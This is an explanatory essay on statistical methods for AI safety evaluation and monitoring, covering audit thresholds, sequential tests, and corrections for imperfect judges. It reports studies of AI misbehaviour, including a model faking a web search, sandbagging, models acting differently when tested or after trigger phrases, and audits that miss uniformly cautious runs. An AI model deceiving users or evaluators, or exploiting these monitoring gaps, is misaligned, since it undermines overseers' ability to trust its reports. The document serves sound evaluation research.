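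Public safety tests are far smaller. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that if a new model halved the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator using AdvBench would have only a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement, even with a test that looks only for a decrease. For an 80% chance, the evaluator would need 3,679 prompts per model, or 4,670 with a test that looks for a change in either direction.

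A small sample is enough to detect a large difference. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of how often computer-using agents leak information, used 117 cases in its main experiment, which gave it 80% power only for differences of at least 11.7 percentage points. The differences behind its main conclusions were well above that. But some kinds of leak had as few as 18 cases, so the study described the differences between kinds without testing them for significance.

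### A threshold for misbehaviour nobody has listed

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator knows what to count, but a new model may misbehave in a way that nobody has thought of. Williams and colleagues also wanted to put an upper bound on how often such misbehaviour occurs. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real traffic, they preregistered their method and a prediction that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in ChatGPT at or above a certain rate, which they called the detectable-incidence threshold.

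They planned to audit a sample of about 700,000 replies by searching for unfamiliar misbehaviour and then separately reviewing what the search found. They assumed the audit would notice any new type that appeared at least 10 times. A type whose true rate would produce an average of 10 cases in a sample of that size would appear nine times or fewer, and so escape, nearly half the time. A type with an average of 15 cases would escape about 7% of the time.

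Williams and colleagues also had to allow for several new types at once, since each could be missed. They set a maximum of 10 types and a total error of 5%. The chance of missing at least one type can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so they allowed each type a tenth of the total, or 0.5%. A type with an expected count of 20 has a 0.5% chance of appearing nine times or fewer, so the threshold is 20 in 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

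For the same sample, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000, nearly seven times lower. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten appearances. If one appearance were enough, allowing for ten types would raise the expected count only from 3 to 5.3, but requiring ten appearances raises it to 20. The maximum of ten types is a guess, but allowing for 100 would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000.

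The assumption of perfect recall matters much more. If the audit recognized only half of the cases and still needed to recognize ten to identify a new type, the expected count would have to be 40, and the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000.

The audit might also overlook a whole type of misbehaviour, perhaps because it looks like ordinary good work. A larger sample wouldn't help. Suppose ten new types were all common enough to appear many times, and the audit had an independent 95% chance of noticing each. It would still miss at least one about 40% of the time, eight times the total error that Williams and colleagues allowed.

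Williams and colleagues had one known case to check the audit against. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, which OpenAI called "calculator hacking". When the researchers later ran the automated audit on a simulation of that model's release, they found that it would have caught the problem beforehand. They describe this as limited evidence about the audit's sensitivity because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. In GPT-5.4's traffic, calculator hacking occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, about 12 times the threshold of 2.86, so the audit may still miss behaviours near the threshold.

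One success in one attempt is also very little data, and it is compatible with a recall as low as 5%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. OpenAI could test the assumption better by planting invented types of misbehaviour in a sample and seeing how many the audit found. The audit would have to find all of 59 planted types to support a claim of 95% recall with 95% confidence.

The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found no new type of misbehaviour, as predicted. This is good evidence against a new misbehaviour that is common and easy to recognize, but it is still compatible with a good deal of harm. At the 2.6 billion messages a day that ChatGPT handled in June 2025, a behaviour just below the threshold would occur about 74,000 times a day.

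Much rarer failures could still be catastrophic. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A sample of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing a case (1−e⁻⁰·¹ ≈ 0.095). The sample would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of containing at least one case, and 200 million to meet the audit's standard of a 99.5% chance of at least ten. For failures this rare, evaluators have to make the failure more likely in the test and then correct for having done so.

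### Declaring a dangerous capability absent

Developers and regulators often want to know whether a model can do something dangerous. One success shows that it can, but no number of failed attempts can show that it can't. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) therefore replaces the claim that a model cannot do something with the claim that it succeeds less often than a safety threshold, *p*₀.

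The test is one-sided because the evaluator only wants to know whether the model's true success rate is below the threshold, *p*₀. She assumes that the rate is at least *p*₀, and can reject that assumption only if a model at the threshold would rarely do as badly as the one she tested. With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% error rate, she can reject it if the model fails all of 299 independent attempts. A hundred failures would be too few, because a model at the threshold would fail all 100 attempts about 37% of the time.

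A test can also be too small to reliably clear a model whose success rate is below the threshold. With 299 attempts, a single success prevents the evaluator from declaring the capability absent. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time is well below the 1% threshold, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 attempts without a success. To have an 80% chance of clearing it, the evaluator would need to run about 2,000 attempts and allow a suitable number of successes.

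Testing for several capabilities takes more attempts per capability. If she wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of ten capabilities, she can divide that 5% among them, as OpenAI did with its new types. She then needs 528 clean attempts for each capability instead of 299. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also give a version of the test that can stop early, which uses up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent.

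A reanalysis of published evaluation data found that several widely cited negative results came from tests too small to support the accompanying policy claims. The models may still lack the capabilities tested, since a small test can reach a correct conclusion. The finding also depends on the threshold each policy claim implies. One hundred attempts without a success support a claim that the success rate is below 3%, but not that it is below 1%.

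Kaur reviewed eight public test sets and reached a similar conclusion about rare harms. Seven of them, including AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, have at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%. None can rule out a rate of one in 1,000, because that takes 2,995 prompts and the largest set, a version of SafetyBench, has 2,100 questions. This comparison is only about size, and the sets don't all measure the same thing. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and XSTest, another of the eight, measures how often models refuse harmless requests.

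Kaur also calculates how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean answers, the lower rate is about 14 times as likely as the higher one. If the two candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result makes the lower rate only 1.3 times as likely, so the evaluator has learned almost nothing.

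These numbers assume that the evaluator draws prompts from a fixed list. A skilled team that adapts its attack to the model's answers may need far fewer attempts. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, such a team succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the unsafe model showed the behaviour in one in 1,000 answers to the fixed list, and the acceptable model half as often, one failed campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 clean answers. The whole campaign counts as one attempt, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the team chooses each prompt based on the last answer.

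The 90% figure would also need evidence. Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability, and says that developers often build such models but almost never report the result. Without that check, repeated failures might only show that the testers were not very good.

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a template for arguing that a model is too weak to be unacceptably dangerous. The template includes an explanation of why the tests were sufficient, which could cite evidence that the testers followed best practice for countering sandbagging and for drawing out the model's full capabilities. The institute considers this kind of argument good for models with low enough capabilities, but says that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the level at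 which a model would need stronger safeguards.

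## When is a departure from the base rate an alarm?

In the first example, the evaluator had a base rate of 2% and decided to hold back the new version if she found 30 or more flawed programs in 1,000. A threshold like this starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong, which here means that the new version still writes flawed programs 2% of the time. She decides how often she will accept an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, and sets the threshold to match. If the null hypothesis is true, a threshold of 30 produces an alarm in about one pool in 50.

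In a very large pool, a null hypothesis of exactly 2% can lead to an alarm over a trivial change. If the true rate were 2.05%, a million programs would contain about 500 more flaws than expected, which is 3.6 standard deviations and enough to trigger the alarm. Few companies would delay a release over one extra flaw in 2,000 programs. The evaluator can avoid such alarms by tolerating changes she considers too small to matter. Suppose she tolerates any rate up to 2.5%. To keep false alarms at one in 50 for a version right at that limit, she has to raise the threshold for 1,000 programs from 30 to 36. Her count of 34 then no longer triggers an alarm. Her best estimate of the rate, 3.4%, is still above the limit, but 34 flaws in 1,000 programs are too few to rule out a true rate of 2.5%.

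### What each mistake costs

The right threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the rate is still 2% or has risen to 3%. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely her count would be at 3% than at 2%. She minimizes the expected harm by holding back the release whenever this ratio exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

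| Cost of a miss | Hold back at | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times that of a false alarm | 20 flaws | 53% | 2% |
| Equal to that of a false alarm | 25 flaws | 15% | 15% |
| A tenth of that of a false alarm | 31 flaws | 1.3% | 55% |

If a miss would be ten times as bad, she should hold the version back even at 20 flaws, the number she expects from a healthy version. She would then delay more than half of all healthy versions, so a bigger pool would probably be better.

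The threshold depends as much on how likely she thinks damage is as on how harmful each kind of error would be. If she thought a healthy version ten times as likely as a damaged one, that would offset a miss being ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and the threshold would return to 25. The usual 5% false-alarm rate is set without considering either.

### Why repeated looks spoil a test

These calculations assume that the evaluator tests once. But *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that a language model's provider can change what customers receive under the same model name, and that nothing in an old audit result shows that it no longer applies. An evaluator who wants to notice such changes has to keep testing.

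Each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false alarm, because the count drifts up and down by chance and the analyst stops when it happens to be extreme. If she applies an ordinary 5% test to her accumulating results five times, at equal intervals, and stops at the first significant result, her actual false-alarm rate is about 14%. With 20 looks it is about 25%, and if she keeps testing indefinitely, she will eventually get a false alarm.

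*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured false alarms in simulated monitoring of AI products. Among streams where nothing changed, an ordinary test repeated at every new observation gave a false alarm in 75% on one dataset and 67% on another. A method designed for continuous monitoring gave false alarms in about 3%.

The sequential probability ratio test, published by Abraham Wald in 1945, avoids the problem. The evaluator chooses two rates to tell apart, say 2% and 3%, and starts with a score of 1. After checking each program, she multiplies the score by a likelihood ratio. The ratio is 1.5 for a flawed program (3% divided by 2%) and about 0.99 for a clean one (97% divided by 98%). If she accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, she concludes that the rate has risen when the score reaches 16 (0.80/0.05), and that it hasn't when the score falls to 0.21 (0.20/0.95). She keeps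 checking programs until the score reaches one of these limits.

On average she would need about 690 programs if the rate were 2% and 860 if it were 3%. A test with a fixed sample size and the same error rates would need about 1,400.

The evaluator can check the score after every program because it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97/0.98), which is exactly 1. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. So the evaluator can drop the lower limit, sound the alarm only at 20, and monitor forever with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

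A monitor that runs for a long time can become slow to detect a change, because its score falls while the version is healthy. After 5,000 programs from a healthy version, the score would typically have fallen to about 0.00006. If the rate then rose to 3%, it would take about 5,700 more programs to reach 20, compared with about 1,400 for a score that started afresh. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) deals with this by combining scores that start at different times. A weighted sum of fair games is still a fair game, so the guarantee against false alarms still holds.

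### The behavioural-shift audit

Wald's test needs a specific alternative rate, such as 3%, but an auditor may not know how a model will change. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed alternative with a bet that improves as the data come in.

The auditor gives the same prompt to an approved model and to the current one. She doesn't need access to the inside of either. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for toxicity for example. A small neural network then converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. Its training on earlier answers pushes it to give high numbers to scores typical of the approved model and low numbers to scores typical of the current one. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it, after each prompt, by

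(1 + φ(*b*) − φ(*b*′)) / e^ε

where *b* is the approved model's score, *b*′ is the current model's, φ is the network's conversion and ε is the tolerance.

With ε set to zero for now, wealth grows by 40% if φ is 0.2 for the approved model's harmless answer and −0.2 for the current model's toxic one. If the answers are swapped, wealth shrinks by 40%. When the two models behave alike, both outcomes are equally likely, so the network can't win on average no matter what it has learned. The auditor can therefore stop at any time and sound the alarm if wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate. For α = 5%, that threshold is 20, which would take nine 40% gains in a row to reach. The network has to place each bet before it trains on the answers, since otherwise it could bet on results it had already seen.

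A positive tolerance ε works like a small fee on each bet, offsetting any winnings from a difference within the tolerance. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the two models as the largest average gap in φ that any network of the permitted type could detect. If that distance is no more than ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which never exceeds 1. Only a larger distance can make wealth grow in the long run.

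### What the audit detected

Richter and colleagues first ran the audit with no tolerance. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50,000 unsafe answers, which damaged their safety training. They saved ten versions of each model during fine-tuning and compared them with the originals on prompts that tend to draw toxic text. With up to 2,000 prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate, the audit detected even the least changed versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs, and it needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When they compared each original with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%.

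In a second experiment, the researchers looked for side effects of harmless training by training five copies of Llama 3 on tasks unrelated to toxicity. All five became more toxic. The researchers set the audit's tolerance to the distance that changing settings such as temperature would produce in the original model, and the audit still detected all five copies in every run. The most toxic copy, which was trained to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version of Llama 3 deliberately trained to refuse less.

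The translation experiments show how much an alarm depends on the tolerance. Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the change in score from adding worked examples to the prompt, and then replaced Llama 3 with Aya, a multilingual model. With the smaller versions, the swap raised the average translation score from 0.17 to 0.30, while worked examples raised it only to 0.18. The audit detected the swap in nearly every run after 100 prompts. With the larger versions, the swap raised the score from 0.079 to 0.123, but worked examples alone raised it to 0.121. Ten runs of up to 600 prompts produced no alarm, even though the score had risen by more than half. The swap between the smaller models also improved translation, so an alarm from this audit means that behaviour has changed, and someone still has to check whether it got worse.

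Choosing ε is hard because the estimated distance between the original Llama 3 and its damaged versions kept growing as the researchers used more data. A tolerance estimated from a small sample may therefore be too low for a large one. The audit also isn't designed to find a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted to appear only in response to a rare trigger. Ordinary prompts would seldom set it off.

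### Later sequential monitors

Some later work applies the same kind of bet to companies that pass users' requests to a language model and may secretly substitute a cheaper one. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a betting test took an average of about 28 queries to detect a substitute of a different size from the same family, and about 68 to detect a different model. The detection rate was above 99% for both. When only the temperature differed, the test raised an alarm in fewer than 1% of runs of 200 queries. If a sequential test hasn't raised an alarm, there may be no change, or the change may be too small for the test to have detected yet.

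Li's monitor also checks whether the AI judge has changed, so that nobody mistakes a change in the judge for a change in the product. After every five new items, the judge re-rates one of 200 old answers that people have already rated. If those ratings shift, the judge has changed. When Li made a real judge stricter by changing its instructions, the monitor correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and wrongly identified the product in the other ten. On the second dataset, where the change had a larger effect, it was correct in all 120 runs.

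A monitor can only detect problems in the data it receives. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a company that releases some updates based on test results alone and tries doubtful ones on users first. In a simulation where test results stopped predicting real outcomes only for the updates that skipped the trial, a monitor that used data from the trials detected the change in 1.7% of runs. The paper proposes also checking real outcomes for a random sample of the updates that skipped the trial, and feeding them into a sequential test that limits false alarms over the monitor's lifetime.

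### Many comparisons at once

Testing many behaviours raises the chance of a false alarm, just as looking many times does. If an evaluator tests 20 independent categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed in any of them, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error among the tests, as OpenAI did with its new types of misbehaviour. With 20 categories and a total of 5%, each category gets 0.25%. This works even if the categories are related, but it raises the threshold for each one. Luck alone would produce 34 flawed programs in about one pool in 400, or 0.25%, so the finding that looked strong in the first example would only just count as an alarm if security flaws were one of 20 categories.

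A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the average share of false alarms among the alarms raised. In the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the evaluator calculates each category's p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme. She ranks the 20 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75%, and so on. She finds the last p-value that is within its limit and raises an alarm for that category and all those ranked before it.

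Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.7% and 0.9%, and the rest are above 5%. Bonferroni gives one alarm and Benjamini–Hochberg gives four. If an alarm only means someone reads a few hundred outputs, all four are probably worth having. If any single alarm would stop a release, Bonferroni is the safer choice. Unlike Bonferroni's guarantee, Benjamini–Hochberg's false discovery guarantee also requires the categories to be independent or to rise and fall together in certain ways.

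Pooling everything into one test avoids the correction for multiple tests, but it can hide a problem that affects only part of the pool. Li simulated a decline in one quality of a chatbot's answers on one topic. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the decline. Using a separate monitor for each of the 30 combinations of topic and quality did detect it, even though the correction raised the wealth each monitor needed for an alarm from 10 to 300.

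### Outputs that resemble each other

Outputs from the same user tend to be alike, because people return to the same subjects and phrase requests in the same way. If each user contributes *m* outputs and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the count is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times the binomial variance. With ten outputs per user and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times the binomial value.

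Suppose the evaluator's 1,000 programs came from 100 users with ten programs each. Her standard deviation would be 6.1 instead of 4.4, so 34 flaws would exceed the expected 20 by 2.3 standard deviations instead of 3.2. A threshold of 30 would give false alarms about 6% of the time instead of 2%. Her 1,000 programs would carry as much information as about 526 independent ones, or about 92 if they came from ten users with 100 programs each.

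Overdispersion is variation beyond what independent draws would produce. When it arises because flaws cluster within users, the evaluator can allow for it by estimating the spread from the differences between users' totals, or by taking only one program from each user. A sequential test has the same problem. If a user's last three programs were flawed, the chance of a flaw in the next one is higher than 2%, so the bet behind the test is no longer fair and the guarantee against false alarms fails.

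### When the base rate moves by itself

Rates can also change from week to week while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much the rate of each kind of misbehaviour varied during one model's deployment with how much it changed from one model to the next. The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between neighbouring deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the changes between deployments were larger, so the biggest changes came with a new model.

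Some of the variation within a deployment may come from changes OpenAI made while the models were in use, rather than from natural drift. These included updates to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Some of the variation must also be counting noise. The GPT-5 sample had about 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks. If these were spread evenly, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear only once or twice a week, so its weekly rate could easily double by chance. The comparison therefore doesn't establish how much the underlying rates moved.

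Even moderate drift would make a binomial threshold far too sensitive, though. If we treat GPT-5.2's harassment rate of 56.0 per 100,000 as exact, 700,000 replies should contain 392 cases, with a standard deviation of about 20. GPT-5.4's rate of 63.4 gives 444 cases, which is 2.6 standard deviations too many. If the true rate also drifts between periods with a standard deviation of 15%, or about 59 cases, the total standard deviation rises to 62 and the same excess is only 0.8 standard deviations. Hateful content, which rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 between the same two models, would still be far outside the normal range.

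The evaluator needs data from more weeks. Collecting more replies from the same weeks wouldn't help, because drift affects all of them together. With ten times as many replies, the binomial standard deviation would fall from 5% of the expected count to 1.6%, but the drift would still be 15%. She can measure how much the rate varied over a long period in which the model and its instructions stayed the same, subtract the part due to counting noise, and allow for the rest when she sets her threshold.

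### Changes that don't show in the total

A model can also change without any change in its overall rate, if it improves on some prompts and gets worse on others. To notice this, an evaluator has to look at which prompts it fails. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, do so with a method that examiners developed for human tests. They collected answers from up to 192 models to more than 5,000 prompts from eight safety benchmarks. The probability that a model gives the answer that the benchmark rewards is

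*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model that fails easy prompts and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern, even if its total is ordinary.

The researchers used this to look for models that behave differently when they are being tested. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible on every prompt, only in the category of harm where the model was weakest, or only after a trigger phrase. They then flagged any run whose pattern was less probable than the patterns of 90% of 171 ordinary models, which sets the false-alarm rate at 10%. This caught 90% of the runs with caution in one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. But it caught only 35% of the runs with caution on every prompt, because a model that is cautious throughout looks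 like an ordinary cautious model.

For those runs, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues re-estimated the model's ability from 40 prompts and compared the result with an earlier estimate. This caught 84% of them. The two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs of every kind, but using both also means accepting the false alarms of both. Even a 10% false alarm rate is high if the problem is rare. If ten models in 1,000 behaved differently on one category of harm, the first test would flag about nine of them along with 99 ordinary models.

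Individual answers can also distinguish models whose scores are nearly the same. The 40-prompt ability test failed to separate 41 of 8,911 pairs of models on any benchmark, but the models in those pairs got different results on a median of 1,052 prompts. The researchers then sent 500 prompts to 16 online model services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models by matching the answers to earlier records. This comparison needs its own base rate because a service doesn't give exactly the same answers twice, so the researchers collected answers from the same service repeatedly to measure it. They tested only models that had been told to change their behaviour, and a model trained to evade these checks might be harder to catch.

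## How does an imperfect judge distort the rate?

The thresholds described so far assume that the evaluator knows which outputs are harmful. In a large pool, she usually has only the judge's labels, and the judge misses some harmful outputs and flags some harmless ones. The judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs it flags.

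Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 20 of every 100,000 replies, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 replies, the judge will catch about 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 100 of the 99,980 harmless ones. The measured rate is therefore about 118 per 100,000, nearly six times the true rate, and only about 15% of the flagged replies are dangerous.

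If the developer halves the true rate, the judge will catch 9 dangerous replies per 100,000 and still flag about 100 harmless ones, so the reported rate will fall by only about 8%, to about 109 per 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the evaluator would need about 235,000 replies from each version with perfect labels, but about 2.2 million with this judge's labels.

### Why most of the flags are wrong

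This judge labels 99.9% of harmless replies correctly, but most of its flags could still be wrong if the behaviour is rare enough. Estimating how trustworthy a flag is from the judge's accuracy alone is called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other models, traces the idea to 1973 work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

The table shows what the same judge would report at different true rates.

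| True rate per 100,000 | Reported rate per 100,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,090 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 999 | 90% |
| 100 | 190 | 47% |
| 20 | 118 | 15% |
| 2 | 102 | 2% |

At a true rate of about 1%, the misses and the false positives cancel out. Above that, the reported rate is too low, but never less than 90% of the true rate. Below it, the reported rate is too high, by a factor that grows without limit as the true rate falls, because there are still about 100 false positives however few dangerous replies there are.

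Real rates are often in the lower part of the table, as OpenAI's measurements of GPT-5.4 suggest.

The problem may not show up in tests of the judge. If half the replies in a test set were dangerous, 99.9% of this judge's flags would be right. *PreAct-Bench* therefore reports the share of flags that would be right if 8% of cases were bad, a rate taken from studies of how often users make malicious requests. Many behaviours studied in this field are hundreds of times rarer than that.

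*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect on detectors that look for agents under an attacker's control. One detector scored a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen unattacked one 87.9% of the time. When its threshold was set to catch 80% of attacks and 2% of runs were attacked, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. If only 0.1% of runs were attacked, 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

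The detector's false positive rate also depended on what the harmless runs were like. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs, 21.8% of runs in which an attack had failed, and 38.7% of especially difficult harmless cases. An evaluator therefore can't use one false positive rate for a judge in every setting.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows both of the judge's error rates, she can work back from the reported rate to the true one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let *p* be the true rate, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *q* the rate that the judge reports. Flags come from harmful outputs, which make up a share *p* of the pool, and from harmless ones, which make up the rest:

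*q* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*p*

Subtracting *f* and dividing by (*s* − *f*) gives the correction:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, this is (118 − 100)/0.899, or 20 per 100,000. After the improvement it is (109 − 100)/0.899, or 10.

The correction makes the most difference when the behaviour is uncommon. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false positive rate of 3.2%. With those error rates, a reported rate of 5% becomes 2.1% after correction, while one of 20% stays at 20%.

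A fairly crude detector can therefore give a good estimate of a common problem. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 31,132 "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that AI agents can load, and flagged 26.1% as having a security vulnerability. In a check against 200 skills that people had labelled, the scanner missed 11 of 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of 137 safe ones. Its false positive rate of 5.8% is nearly 60 times that of the chatbot's judge, but correcting for both kinds of error only changes the estimate to 26.4%. The change is small because, when about a quarter of skills are vulnerable, the scanner misses about as many vulnerable skills as it wrongly flags safe ones.

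For rare behaviour, the correction subtracts one large number from another to find a small one. If the evaluator thought the chatbot judge's false positive rate was 0.12% when it was really 0.1%, she would estimate the true rate as (118 − 120)/0.899, or about −2 per 100,000. If she thought it was 0.08%, she would get 42. Misjudging the sensitivity matters far less. Using 85% or 95% instead of 90% would only change the estimate from 20 to about 21 or 19.

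Chance can also produce a negative estimate even when she knows both error rates exactly. The number of flags in 100,000 replies has a standard deviation of about 11, so in about 4% of such pools the judge will flag fewer than 100 replies. She could replace a negative estimate with zero, but that would make a very uncertain result look like evidence of safety.

A poor judge makes the corrected rate less stable, because the correction divides by (*s* − *f*), which statisticians call Youden's *J*. *J* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In one comparison in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), *J* was about 0.44, so the correction more than doubled any error in the reported rate. When *J* is zero, the correction can't be calculated, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows it only when the judge does better than guessing.

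### How many labels it takes

Suppose people label 25,000 harmless replies to estimate a judge's false positive rate. If the true rate is 0.1%, the judge will flag about 25 of them, with a standard deviation of 5. The estimate will typically be off by about 20%, which is enough to move the corrected rate from 20 to −2 or 42.

Measuring a better judge's error rate takes more labels, because its mistakes are rarer. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.01% to within about 20% takes about 250,000 labelled harmless outputs. The corrected rate would then have an uncertainty of about 2.2 per 100,000. People could instead label 250,000 randomly chosen replies and count the dangerous ones, which would give a standard deviation of about 2.8 per 100,000. The judge would therefore add little, unless the evaluator could reuse the judge's measured error rates on later pools.

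People only have to read the flagged replies, not all 250,000, because a reply that the judge passed can't be a false positive. The better judge would flag about 70 replies, and readers would find that about 45 were dangerous and 25 harmless. The evaluator can then work with only the 45 confirmed cases.

Having people check the flags helps even more with the original judge. They would confirm about 18 of its 118 flags per 100,000 replies before the improvement and 9 of 109 afterwards. The evaluator would need about 260,000 replies from each version to detect that change, instead of 2.2 million, and her readers would check about 600 flags in total.

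But if the readers wrongly confirmed 5% of the false flags, they would add 5 per 100,000 to a true rate of 20. Reading the flagged replies also can't reveal the dangerous ones the judge missed. If the judge's sensitivity is 90%, it misses about two dangerous replies per 100,000, so a random sample of 10,000 unflagged replies would probably contain none. The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity from dangerous replies she already knows about, which may be easier to recognize than the ones she hasn't found. If the real sensitivity were 45%, the 18 confirmed cases would imply a true rate of 40 per 100,000.

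### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), combines human and machine labels without estimating the judge's two error rates. The judge labels the whole pool, and people label a small random sample of it. The evaluator measures the judge's average error on the sample and subtracts it from the judge's rate for the pool.

Suppose the judge flags 8.3% of 50,000 replies. In a random sample of 1,000 of those replies, it flags 9.0%, while people find 6.0% harmful. The judge's rate is 3.0 percentage points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the pool is 8.3% − 3.0%, or 5.3%.

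The same sum can start from the human labels: 6.0% + (8.3% − 9.0%) = 5.3%. The judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the pool, which suggests that the sample has a larger share of harmful replies, so the evaluator lowers the human figure a little. A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the part in brackets by a weight, which the evaluator chooses to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is little better than guessing, the weight is close to zero and the estimate is almost the same as the human one, whereas Rogan–Gladen would divide by a number close to zero.

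Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples, even plain PPI gives a more precise estimate than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They took 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairs of models, used 10% as the human-labelled sample, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest.

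Over 1,000 random splits of the data, PPI++ gave 90% confidence intervals that were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out few possible win rates. For some pairs, intervals based on the uncorrected labels never contained the true rate.

Both judges were weak, with *J* between 0.14 and 0.46, and each sample had fewer than 50 human labels. Rogan–Gladen does particularly badly under these conditions. The true rates were near 50%, and Chen and colleagues simulated none below 10%. PPI++ helps little when the behaviour is rare, because a random sample will contain hardly any cases. In the chatbot example, 10,000 human labels would include about two dangerous replies. By the paper's variance formula, even unlimited machine labels from that judge would narrow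 the interval by only about 7%.

PPI also requires the human-labelled sample to have the same mix of cases as the pool. The chatbot judge's rate is 98 per 100,000 too high in real use, but it would be about five percentage points too low on a test set in which half the replies were dangerous. Correcting the real-use rate with the average error from that test set would give a useless answer. Rogan–Gladen can use such a test set, provided that the judge classifies its examples as well as it classifies replies in real use, because sensitivity and the false positive rate are measured separately.

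*Causal Judge Evaluation* found this advantage in a test of its own method, which uses labelled examples to convert judge scores into estimates of quality. The method was more precise than Rogan–Gladen for the same number of labels. But when the test changed the share of positive cases in the labelled set to 30% or 70%, the method's estimates were off by 14 percentage points, while Rogan–Gladen's average error stayed below one point.

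*Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to use PPI to test whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. Whatever the method, it is a mistake to compare the judge's raw rate with a limit on the true rate. If the limit is 10 per 100,000, the chatbot judge's raw rate will be about 109 per 100,000 for a model exactly at the limit.

### Pinterest's prevalence system

The image-sharing company Pinterest has dealt with these problems in a system that runs daily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to posts that break its rules. The arithmetic is the same for users' posts as for a model's outputs.

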